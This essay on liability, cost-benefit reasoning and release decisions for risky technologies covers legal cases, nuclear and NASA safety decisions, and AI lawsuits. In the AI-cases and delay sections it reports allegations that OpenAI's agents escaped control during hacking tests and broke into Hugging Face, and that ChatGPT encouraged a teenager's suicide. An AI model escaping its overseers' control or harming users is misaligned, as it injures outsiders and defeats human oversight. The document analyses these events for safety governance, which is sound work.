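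The reduced award was also much smaller than the $21 million the repairs would have cost, so the award alone would not have given Ford a financial reason to make them. But Ford faced more than a hundred other lawsuits over such accidents.

### Punishing companies for doing the sums

The appeal court criticised Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", but the Hand formula also requires comparing lives with money. Weeks before the Grimshaw jury's verdict, California's highest court had approved a test for defective design that weighs a product's risks against its benefits. A company that follows this approach has to write down figures that a jury may find repellent.

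In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) had almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a car accident. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits and decided against the improvement. In others, it had done no such analysis. The mock jurors tended to punish the company more if it had done the analysis, even when the analysis was sound. They also awarded higher punitive damages when the company had used a higher value for a life, apparently because they took that figure as a starting point.

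Real verdicts fit this pattern, though they can't prove it. Viscusi describes a case where a six-year-old boy died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. A better latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeal court later overturned. Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child, when they should multiply the 50 cents by the number of vehicles and the death by its probability.

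Mock jurors do not deliberate together or see the victims, so the experiment can't show how large the effect is in court. Viscusi's follow-up, *Punitive Damages*, again found that jurors punished companies for such analyses, but the size of the awards depended on how the lawyers presented the figures. Judges may do better, since Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than the jurors did.

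Jurors may also have a better reason for anger than Viscusi allows. A written analysis proves that the company knew about the danger, and people commonly judge a deliberate choice more harshly than an oversight. But if the analysis was sound, jurors have no reason under negligence law to find the choice careless.

### Whether liability discourages testing

If a written analysis can hurt a company in court, its lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. Viscusi blames the courts' hostility to risk analysis for General Motors' failure to think systematically about safety before the ignition switch recall. Some GM staff took no notes because they thought the lawyers disliked note-taking, which supports his explanation. But it is incomplete, because GM's engineers also misunderstood how the switch affected the airbags.

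Ramakrishnan defends negligence law for AI but fears that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the dangers of their own models. Because society depends heavily on developers to discover those dangers, Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse."

A company can be liable in negligence for a hazard it should have known about, but its ignorance can still help it in court. The injured person has to prove that a reasonable test would have revealed the fault, which is harder when nobody ran one. Punitive damages are also less likely, because a company can't consciously disregard a danger it never noticed. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co., the jury's original punitive award was about fifty times the compensation.

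If a company finds a fault in testing and repairs it, it pays for the repair but avoids the lawsuit, whereas if it releases the product unchanged, the test becomes evidence against it. Liability therefore discourages testing most at companies that doubt they would act on the results. AI developers also can't completely remove many of the faults they find, so even a conscientious developer will release models with documented dangers, some of which will eventually hurt someone.

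Evidence on the size of the effect is indirect. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) reports that companies with moderate liability costs spent more on product research than those with low costs, while very high costs were associated with less research. Viscusi acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate, and research spending is not the same as looking for hazards.

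Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies' risk analyses. American federal courts already give repairs similar protection, since a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove the company was negligent. Keeping safety tests completely secret would go too far, because Grimshaw could hardly have shown what Ford knew without the crash tests. Under a narrower rule, judges could let jurors see test results but tell them not to hold the mere existence of a cost analysis against the company.

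### AI cases in the courts

Three American cases show how these arguments work when the product is AI. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided Benavides v. Tesla, about a 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran past the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

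The claims that reached the jury were for defective design and failure to warn, so this was a product liability case. But much of the argument concerned foreseeable misuse. The plaintiffs said Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, which the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers prevent. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and had accepted responsibility for the crash. Tesla said it would appeal the verdict, and in early 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn it.

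The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 (Raine v. OpenAI). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over months of conversations, that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, and that the company had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, and argued in its response that November that he had misused the service and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

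If the allegation about the flags is true, the court may have to decide whether a company knows something that only its software has detected. A person who read those messages would clearly have known of the danger. An automatic flag that nobody reads is closer to a warning that the tester wrote but never sent, but OpenAI designed the system and could have arranged for someone to read the flags. Ramakrishnan lists the case among the first major group of injury suits over general-purpose models, which courts had begun to hear by 2026.

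On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies, and admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

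Despite the word "foreseeable", the complaint's title page cites no negligence claim. It cites California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets the state seek penalties for misleading statements without proving that anyone suffered an injury. It also cites a law that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, a condition that harms the community at large. Under that law, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to remove the danger.

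Foreseeability may still matter, but actual knowledge could matter more. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeal court based nuisance liability on evidence that manufacturers had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The distinction is important because a company that ignored the signs knew about them, while one that missed them may only have been careless. The dates of the 80 incidents also matter, because OpenAI could have taken warning only from those it knew about before the attack.

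Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December. Its published account suggests it may argue that the agents used software flaws nobody had known about. That defence concerns the exact course of the attack, whereas the state describes the general kind of attack. The state will probably quote OpenAI's admission that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response.

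## How to weigh a known hazard against a release date

After someone has been harmed, a court asks what the company should have done. A company warned before a release must make that judgment in advance, usually with less evidence and only days before the launch. It can release the system on time, or wait and use the extra weeks to try to find and fix the fault.

### When waiting is worth the cost

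Let p be the chance that the hazard is real, q the chance that waiting leads to a repair, and H the harm that a repair would avoid. If the company waits T weeks and each week costs d, waiting is worthwhile when

p × q × H > T × d

This is the Hand formula with delay as the precaution. Suppose a company is about to launch an AI agent that pays businesses' bills, and a tester reports that forged invoices may trick it into paying criminals. A four-week delay would cost $5 million a week. The engineers think they have an 80% chance of fixing the fault in that time, and the fraud would cost $500 million if they didn't fix it.

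The delay costs 4 × $5 million, or $20 million. If the fault is real, the delay prevents 0.8 × $500 million, or $400 million, of harm on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if p, the probability that the fault is real, is above 20/400, or 5%.

The company only needs to know whether p is above or below 5%. If three engineers estimate it at 10%, 20% and 40%, they should all vote to wait, despite their wide disagreement. In the earlier example of a company with 500 warnings, harm followed 20% of the detailed warnings and about 0.2% of the others. If the figures for the payment agent applied to all 500 warnings, each detailed warning would justify a four-week delay, but none of the others would. A manager who used the overall average of 1% would never delay.

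The value of q depends on what the company does with the time. If it postpones the launch but assigns nobody to work on the fault, q is close to zero and the $20 million buys almost nothing.

### When the company decides alone

So far the calculation has counted everybody's losses. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, or $50 million, because its customers would lose most of the stolen money and few would win it back in court. The company would still pay the whole $20 million cost of the delay. If the fault is real, waiting would save the company an average of only 0.8 × $50 million, or $40 million, so its break-even value of p is 20/40, or 50%.

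When p is between 5% and 50%, releasing on time benefits the company but leaves the company and its customers worse off overall. At 30%, for example, waiting would cost $20 million and save the company an average of $12 million, but the average saving for the company and its customers combined would be $120 million.

The company could release even if its managers were all honest, accepted the tester's warning, and correctly agreed that p is 30%. If the company bore less than a twentieth of the harm, it would lose money by waiting even if it knew the fault was real.

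A competitor can widen the gap. If losing customers to a rival's launch would double the cost of delay to $10 million a week, the company's break-even would rise to 100%. But the rival would gain those sales, so the break-even for society as a whole might hardly change.

Courts can narrow the gap by making the company pay for more of the harm. If only one victim in ten recovers any money, that victim must receive ten times the loss for the company to face the full cost, which is one argument economists give for punitive damages. Larger awards work only if the company can pay them. A company worth $100 million can't lose more than that, so its break-even could not fall below 25% whatever a court ordered. Leaving the choice to the company is therefore safest when it would bear most of the harm itself and has the money to do so.

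The people who decide on a release may also wait too long if they are blamed more for harm than for delay. A drug regulator, for example, may face public anger over a dangerous medicine but hear little about patients who died waiting for a good one.

### Why the chance to learn favours waiting

The formula covers a single decision, but the company could wait a week, run a test and then decide again. Suppose the test shows for certain whether the fault is real. If the agent is sound, the company releases it and has lost $5 million. If the fault is real, the company waits another four weeks to repair it. The table gives the average gain or loss for everyone together, in millions of dollars, compared with releasing at once.

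| Chance that the fault is real | Wait four weeks | Test for a week, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16 | −1.2 |
| 3% | −8 | +6.4 |
| 20% | +60 | +71 |
| 90% | +340 | +337 |

When p is 3%, a four-week delay isn't worth its cost, but a one-week test is. The test is worthwhile whenever p is above about 1.3%, and it is a better choice than an immediate four-week delay until p reaches 75%. Many warnings that are too weak to justify a delay are therefore strong enough to justify a test. A real test would sometimes give a wrong result, which would make it less valuable.

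The test is valuable because the company can still change its plan after seeing the result, but some releases remove that option. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one choice is irreversible and more information is coming, the reversible choice has extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. They were writing about building on wild land, which a developer can postpone but can't undo.

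An AI developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is in a similar position, because it can't recall the copies. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did within days with the flattering GPT-4o update. Suppose the company with the payment agent could spot the fraud and shut the agent down after a fifth of the harm. Waiting would avoid at most $100 million instead of $500 million, and the break-even chance of a fault for everyone together would rise from 5% to 25%. A 10% chance of a fault would therefore justify delaying a downloadable agent but not one the company could switch off. This assumes somebody notices the problem in time, and OpenAI's staff did not when its agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

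Delaying a release can also cause irreversible losses. If a system would save lives, people it could have saved will die while its release waits for test results.

### What delay can cost

The best-known estimate of such losses concerns driverless cars. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. They modeled American road deaths under 500 sets of assumptions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of the resulting scenarios.

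| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives, or an average of 500 for each week of the twenty-year wait. Early release saved more lives in the long run under every set of assumptions. In the short run it did so in "nearly all conditions", according to the report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

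RAND's model calculates deaths from the user's assumptions about how fast people will buy the cars and how fast the cars will improve. RAND states that the model does not predict either rate, so these results are not forecasts. One important assumption is that cars improve by driving, so a large fleet on public roads becomes safe sooner. In the early-release scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. If developers could reach that level almost as quickly with small test fleets, a regulator who insisted on it would delay release by much less than twenty years.

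Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the right policy was probably between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

A regulator would have trouble applying the 10% rule. Kalra had earlier calculated with Paddock that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that it causes even 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. The rule also assumes that regulators can tell a car that is slightly better on average from one that is worse. A general policy of releasing driverless cars early would have been a poor reason to keep Uber's 2018 test cars on the road.

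Eight years later, one company has much better evidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that average drivers would have had.

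Waymo did this analysis itself, but the crash reports come from a public federal database, so others can check them. Comparing its cars with human drivers is still difficult, partly because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for this, but it used a national estimate that may not fit each city, and it made no such adjustment for serious crashes. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

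Those details alone probably don't explain a gap this large. If the figures are right, there are about three more injury crashes for every million miles that people drive themselves instead of taking a Waymo, so keeping these cars off city streets now would hurt people. The figures don't show that early release was the right policy, because Waymo's cars are far more than 10% safer than human drivers, and the company expanded city by city.

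The harm from a delay generally depends on what people will use in the meantime. Someone who can't take a driverless taxi may travel with a tired or drunk driver. When a company postpones a new version of a chatbot, its users keep the old version, and most of the harm is the company's lost revenue. Before a company counts lives lost by waiting, it should be able to name the people who would be safer with the new system than with what they use now.

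### Where the calculation breaks down

Sometimes nobody knows p even roughly. Suppose the best estimate for the payment agent is 2%, but the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. The best estimate is below the 5% break-even, which favours releasing. But if 0.2% and 20% are equally likely, their average is about 10%, which favours waiting. Uncertainty about a small probability often favours waiting, because the true figure can be much further above the estimate than below it. However, somebody still has to judge how likely each figure is, and for a new kind of failure there may be no evidence to base that judgement on.

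The calculation also fails if the harm has no ceiling. A system might have a one in 10 chance of causing $1 billion of harm, a one in 100 chance of causing $10 billion, a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion, and so on. Each possibility adds $100 million to the average harm. The total is $300 million after three possibilities, $1 billion after ten, and keeps growing without limit, so the answer depends on where the analyst stops counting. The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change in 2009. A sufficiently terrible scenario could then justify any delay, and an equally hopeful one about diseases that AI might cure could justify refusing any delay.

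Another approach is to set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe instead of multiplying that probability by the harm. Nuclear regulators do this, but a 2001 decision shows how such a limit can fail when a delay is expensive.

### Seven weeks at Davis-Besse

In spring 2001, inspectors at a nuclear plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several of the metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the reactor's lid. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside could shoot the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. In August the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors either to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which meant shutting the reactor down, or to explain why it was safe to wait.

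*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, which investigates for Congress, describes what followed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown already planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff first concluded that the plant failed four of the NRC's five safety principles and drafted an order to close it. In late November they told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether it could do anything to change their minds. The next day the company offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling by hand if necessary. The NRC accepted within days, though one of its officials called the measures "window dressing".

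The NRC estimated the risk in three steps:

1. A cracked nozzle would cause a serious leak about once in 50 years.
2. Such a leak would damage the reactor core about one time in 370.
3. Together these added about one chance in 18,500 a year of core damage, which the NRC converted to one in 200,000 for the extra seven weeks.

Even this estimate exceeded the risk levels in the agency's own guidance. The NRC normally refused permanent changes that added more than one chance in 100,000 a year, and its guidance for relaxing a plant's technical limits suggested a maximum of one in two million. Officials replied that the extra risk was temporary and that they had accepted more at other plants. They did not record their reasons at the time.

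When FirstEnergy inspected the reactor in March 2002, it found three cracked nozzles, as the NRC's staff had predicted. It also found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid in the leaking water had corroded through about six inches of steel, leaving only a lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining had bulged and begun to crack. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another two to 13 months. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the repairs and replacement power cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

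The calculation had covered cracks but not corrosion. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added chance of core damage at six in 1,000 over the year before the discovery, about 110 times the earlier annual figure. Some of that increase came from faults in the emergency cooling system that nobody knew about in 2001. The damaged lid alone added more than one in 10,000.

The delay formula shows roughly how much the error mattered. FirstEnergy had spent about $23 million on replacement power during a 42-day shutdown in 2000, so an extra shutdown might have cost roughly that. At a risk of one in 200,000, closing the plant seven weeks early would have been worthwhile only if core damage cost more than $4.6 trillion. If the later estimate is spread evenly over the year, the risk for those seven weeks was about one in 1,200, and the threshold falls to about $28 billion. The cost of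 an accident would have depended largely on whether the building around the reactor held the radiation in.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense, and that it seemed to demand "absolute proof" of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected both findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), he answered that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern, that they had been right about the cracks, and that blaming them for corrosion they did not know about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking." GAO found no records that could settle whether money had influenced the decision.

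The NRC could have known about the corrosion, although Meserve's point about hindsight is fair to the staff who studied the cracks. An internal memo had concluded in 1994 that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, and that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. By FirstEnergy's later estimate, the worst nozzle had been leaking for six to eight years. Workers had also cleaned boric acid out of the plant's air coolers 28 times in under three years. As at Thiokol, the demand for proof was hard to meet, because showing that the reactor was leaking required shutting it down to look.

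Meserve denied that the NRC needed absolute proof to act on a danger to the public. But according to the inspector general's report, the staff chose 31 December because it gave plants a practical five months, and then had to explain why that date was safer than 1 January. No single day is much more dangerous than the one before. Someone who has to defend a deadline day by day will therefore usually lose the argument, so the risk should be judged over the whole delay.

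Much of the NRC's evidence came from the company that would have paid for the shutdown. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections. An AI company that supplies the only estimate of p and pays the whole cost of delay has the same temptation to mislead.

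An early inspection would have found the hole even though nobody was looking for one. People who stop to examine one fault often find others, so a company that considers only the hazard it was warned about will undervalue a pause.

### Rules that favour safety

British law requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase goes back to a 1949 case about the roof and sides of a mine road, in which the court held that the owner could leave out a precaution only if its cost was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, says this test favours safety and should favour it more strongly as the risk grows.

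There is no official figure for "gross". As a starting point, HSE's nuclear inspectors have used a factor of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. With a factor of ten, a company must take a precaution unless it costs more than ten times the harm it would prevent.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, and that has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Removing that danger would prevent an average of £9,283 of harm over the plant's 25 years. If the owner has to spend up to ten times the harm prevented, the limit is about £93,000. That is small compared with 20 deaths because the explosion has only a one in 4,000 chance of happening in those 25 years.

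Applied to the payment agent, the factor lowers the chance at which the company must wait.

| Rule | Company must wait if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|
| Company counts only its own losses | 50% |
| Everyone's losses count equally | 5% |
| Gross disproportion, factor of two | 2.5% |
| Gross disproportion, factor of ten | 0.5% |

The British rules also limit what a company may count as a cost. HSE accepts the cost of a temporary shutdown but not the argument that a particular firm can't afford it. If a delay only postpones income, as when oil is left in the ground until a later year, HSE counts little more than the lost interest. An AI company could object that its product will be out of date within months, so most of the income lost in a four-week delay would never be recovered. That may be true, but the company should have to support it with figures.

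A factor of ten in favour of safety can require society to spend $10 to prevent $1 of harm, and that money might have prevented more harm elsewhere. The factor makes most sense where companies tend to underestimate risks or estimates are very uncertain. When an estimate is uncertain, HSE expects the company to use cautious figures or show that its conclusion would hold under a different assumption.

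Under the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. By that standard, a company can't justify releasing on time by arguing that nobody has proved the hazard, but the principle doesn't specify how long the company should wait. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as NASA's usual launch rule did until the conference call the night before the Challenger launch.

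The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every choice carries some risk. A regulator who banned driverless taxis until their makers proved them safe would leave people with human drivers, whom nobody has proved safe either. The objection is much weaker when the alternative is familiar and tolerable, as it is for the businesses waiting for the payment agent, which can keep paying their own bills for another month.

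### Risks that people have not accepted

All these rules add up gains and losses across different people, and some philosophers object to doing that. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment in a television station during a World Cup match, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers could free him at once by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, or wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon argued that they must free him at once, no matter how many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss comes close to his.

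A release date can raise the same issue. If 20 million users would each lose a dollar's worth of convenience from a four-week delay, the formula counts $20 million against waiting. On Scanlon's view, adding these small losses together does not give a reason to expose one person to a serious injury.

The technician's pain is certain, however, while most hazards are only risks. A ban on exposing anyone to a risk of death without consent would end driving, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who haven't consented. The legal scholar George Fletcher suggested in 1972 that people may impose risks on one another if the risks are roughly mutual. Most pedestrians also travel by car or depend on goods carried by road. Elaine Herzberg, by contrast, gained nothing from Uber's test and imposed no comparable danger on the company. Hugging Face's staff and customers had no part in OpenAI's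 hacking test either.

Consent is also of limited use in a critical system. A patient having a heart attack can't study a triage tool's error rate, even if the hospital posts it in the waiting room. A hospital can protect such patients better by limiting the risk to any one of them, regardless of the tool's total benefit. Britain's HSE applies a limit of this sort by not letting companies use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk.

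The objection therefore works best as an addition to the formula. A company could compare total costs and benefits for small or mutual risks, while refusing to impose a serious risk on a few outsiders for small gains to many customers. People will disagree about which risks are serious, but they can settle that before a launch date is at stake.

### The ship that arrived safely

The English mathematician William Clifford's 1877 essay "The Ethics of Belief" argues against the usual conclusion that a company was right to ignore a warning if nothing bad happened. In his example, a shipowner is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He doubts it is safe and knows he perhaps ought to have it overhauled at great expense. He talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages it has survived and by trusting in Providence. The ship sinks, everyone aboard dies, and he collects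 the insurance.

Clifford held the shipowner responsible for the deaths, even though the owner sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty, only "not found out," if the ship had been sound and had made many more safe voyages.

Because of the insurance, the owner would pay for the whole overhaul but bear almost none of the loss from a sinking, so under the delay formula no warning could make it profitable for him to wait. His ship's past voyages resemble the shuttle flights that returned with burnt O-rings.

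Davis-Besse ran for its extra seven weeks without an accident. On Clifford's view, that doesn't excuse the decision, and the NRC's correct prediction about the cracks doesn't excuse the missing analysis of corrosion. But the NRC's staff were not much like Clifford's shipowner, since they spent months studying the danger instead of stifling their doubts. The FirstEnergy employees who gave the agency false information were more like him, and what they did was worse because they misled others.

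A decision can turn out well through luck even if it wasn't careful. Many people feel that results must still count for something, and they do to a point in law, because compensation depends on the harm done. But a company that wants to learn from its decisions should review the launches that went smoothly as well as the ones that did not.

Clifford never says how likely the ship was to sink or what the overhaul would cost, which leaves a gap in his example. No ship is perfectly safe, so an owner who waited for certainty would never carry anyone. The shipowner was at fault because he had specific doubts and a way to check them, but chose to reassure himself instead. In the earlier example, a one-week test was worthwhile at a 3% chance of a fault, so skipping it would be a bad decision even though the product would be sound 97 times in 100.

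### Deciding before the evidence arrives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a wider version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than good evidence about their dangers emerges. Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may act too late to prevent serious damage.

An argument that governments should wait for evidence before requiring a precaution does not count against a company delaying a release. Companies keep releasing systems while a government waits, but a company that delays a release postpones the public's exposure and can use the time to gather evidence.

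Some evidence will come only from use, as when OpenAI compared its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with real conversations. A company can keep H low by collecting this evidence from a small group of users whose exposure it can end quickly. It can also take precautions that would be worth taking even if the hazard proved imaginary. OpenAI could have taken such a precaution by running its existing monitors on the hacking tests, without first settling how likely a break-in was.

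The medical director faces a small version of this dilemma on Friday afternoon, with better evidence than most people who face it. The tester's results leave little doubt that the fault is real, and the risk to patients now depends mostly on who checks the slow queue. If an extra nurse can recheck everyone in that queue within fifteen minutes, day and night, the director could reasonably switch the tool on. If the rota has no such nurse for Monday night, the department should keep sorting patients by hand and run the tool alongside until one is scheduled.

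## Who decides on release, by what rules, and who can stop it

The medical director has to judge the triage tool's fault one weekend before launch. The hospital could have made this decision easier by agreeing a month earlier on a release gate, a point that a system may pass only if it meets stated safety conditions. A gate for the triage tool might look like this.

| Part of the gate | At the hospital |
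|---|---|
| Conditions fixed beforehand | The tool misses none of the 300 heart attacks without chest pain in the old records, and the rota always has a nurse to recheck the slow queue |
| Evidence that the tool meets them | The software company's results, which hospital staff have repeated on a sample |
| A named person who decides | The medical director |
| A written reason for any waiver | A signed note giving the unmet condition, the added risk and the date on which the waiver ends |
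| Someone outside the schedule who can refuse | The head of patient safety, who has no stake in the project's budget or launch date |

The hospital should set the release conditions before the results arrive, because afterwards everyone knows which conditions would let the launch go ahead. It also needs a way to waive them. If one missed case out of 300 stopped the launch with no appeal, the people who write the next set would probably choose conditions that no tool could fail. Each waiver should be signed and have an end date, so that someone has to look at the fault again.

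The power to stop a release is the hardest part of the process to maintain, because the salary and career of the person who holds it must not depend on the launch.

### NASA's technical authorities

After NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia, the accident board recommended an independent authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver to them. NASA applied the idea to all its spaceflight programmes, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*. It now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. NASA appoints and funds these authorities separately from the programmes they oversee, so a programme manager can't cut the budget of someone who objects (NASA governance handbook, 2023).

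Under NASA's rules for spaceflight programmes, the technical authorities must formally agree before anyone accepts a remaining safety risk. The people who will bear the risk, or their official representatives, must consent too. A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent, which goes to at least two levels of management above the decision. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator, and management's answer is recorded.

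A programme that wants relief from a requirement must give its reasons and assess the risk, and the organisation that set the requirement normally decides. Before Challenger, by contrast, Mulloy could waive a launch constraint he had set himself.

The authorities do not have an absolute veto. A programme manager may proceed "at risk" while others settle a dispute, provided the next level of management knows. The final appeal goes to the administrator, who is also responsible for the launch schedule.

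### Bringing Starliner home empty

In June 2024, five of the 28 small thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed as it carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on a planned eight-day test flight. The crew and controllers got four of them working again and docked. Ground tests that summer showed that valve seals in a similar thruster could swell and block the flow of propellant, but NASA still couldn't predict how the thrusters would behave on the way home.

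NASA decided in August to bring the capsule back empty. SpacePolicyOnline.com's *NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty, Still Confident in Boeing* (2024) lists the groups that officials polled, including all three technical authorities, the programme and the directors of four NASA centres. All of them agreed. Wilmore and Williams had to stay in orbit for more than eight months, and two other astronauts lost their seats on the SpaceX capsule that brought the pair back. These were serious consequences, but refusing was much easier because NASA had another way to bring its crew home.

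Starliner landed safely without its crew, and none of the problems on the way down would have harmed anyone on board. Steve Stich, who managed the programme, still thought returning it empty was the right decision. The Space Review quoted him as saying, "We didn't have confidence in the certainty of the thruster performance." A thruster in the crew module also failed during the return, which left no backup for one direction of control, and a second failure there would have killed anyone on board.

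The decision was better than the process that led to it. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes NASA's later investigation, in which reviewers interviewed 66 people. Some recalled shouting in meetings. Others felt they had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that it was unclear for a long time who was responsible for the risk and who had the authority to decide. NASA had not declared a mishap, which would have put its safety office in charge of the investigation.

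The investigation also criticised the decision to launch. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and NASA accepted the risk of more trouble without resolving the underlying heat problem. NASA had independent technical authorities then too, but such officials can refuse only on the basis of what the programme has found out, and NASA's hands-off contract with Boeing had left it short of data about the spacecraft. In February 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds", according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap* (2026).

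### Flying Artemis II with a known defect

NASA made the opposite decision in the second case. When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule, Orion, returned from the Moon in December 2022, charred material had broken off its heat shield in more than 100 places, leaving some holes over an inch deep. The public did not learn how serious the damage was until NASA's inspector general published close-up photographs in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024).

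Engineers traced the damage to gas that built up inside the shield because the material was not permeable enough to let it out. The evidence for this was good, since the more permeable parts of the same shield had not broken up in that way, as National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* recounts. Artemis II already had a shield with the same weakness. NASA considered flying again without a crew, keeping a crewed flight in low Earth orbit, and using the capsule meant for Artemis III, which had a better shield. It chose instead to fly the existing shield on a steeper path that cut heating from 14 minutes to 8.

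*Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) described the tests that NASA's engineers called "what if we're wrong". The engineers assumed that large pieces of the shield would come off completely, exposed the structure underneath to intense heat for up to ten minutes, and found that the capsule would hold together and the crew would survive. Unlike the precautions on the Aloha aircraft, this precaution did not depend on the engineers' theory being right.

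Artemis II flew in April 2026 and landed safely. Its heat shield had about nine damaged places, according to Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety panel, gave the count. He had also led the independent review of the shield, so he was not a neutral judge of the decision to fly. But the drop from over 100 damaged places to about nine is too large for his opinion to explain.

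One safe landing is weak evidence that the flight was safe. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. The shield's condition is better evidence, because the engineers had predicted much less damage on the new path, and NASA (2026) found that the result matched its ground tests.

NASA's reasoning was mostly sound given what it knew before launch. It had found a cause, tested its explanation, let outsiders review the work and checked what would happen if it was wrong. The four astronauts had doubts at first but came to accept the plan. NASA also kept treating the heat shield as defective and is replacing the material for Artemis III, whereas the shuttle's engineers had come to treat burnt O-rings as normal.

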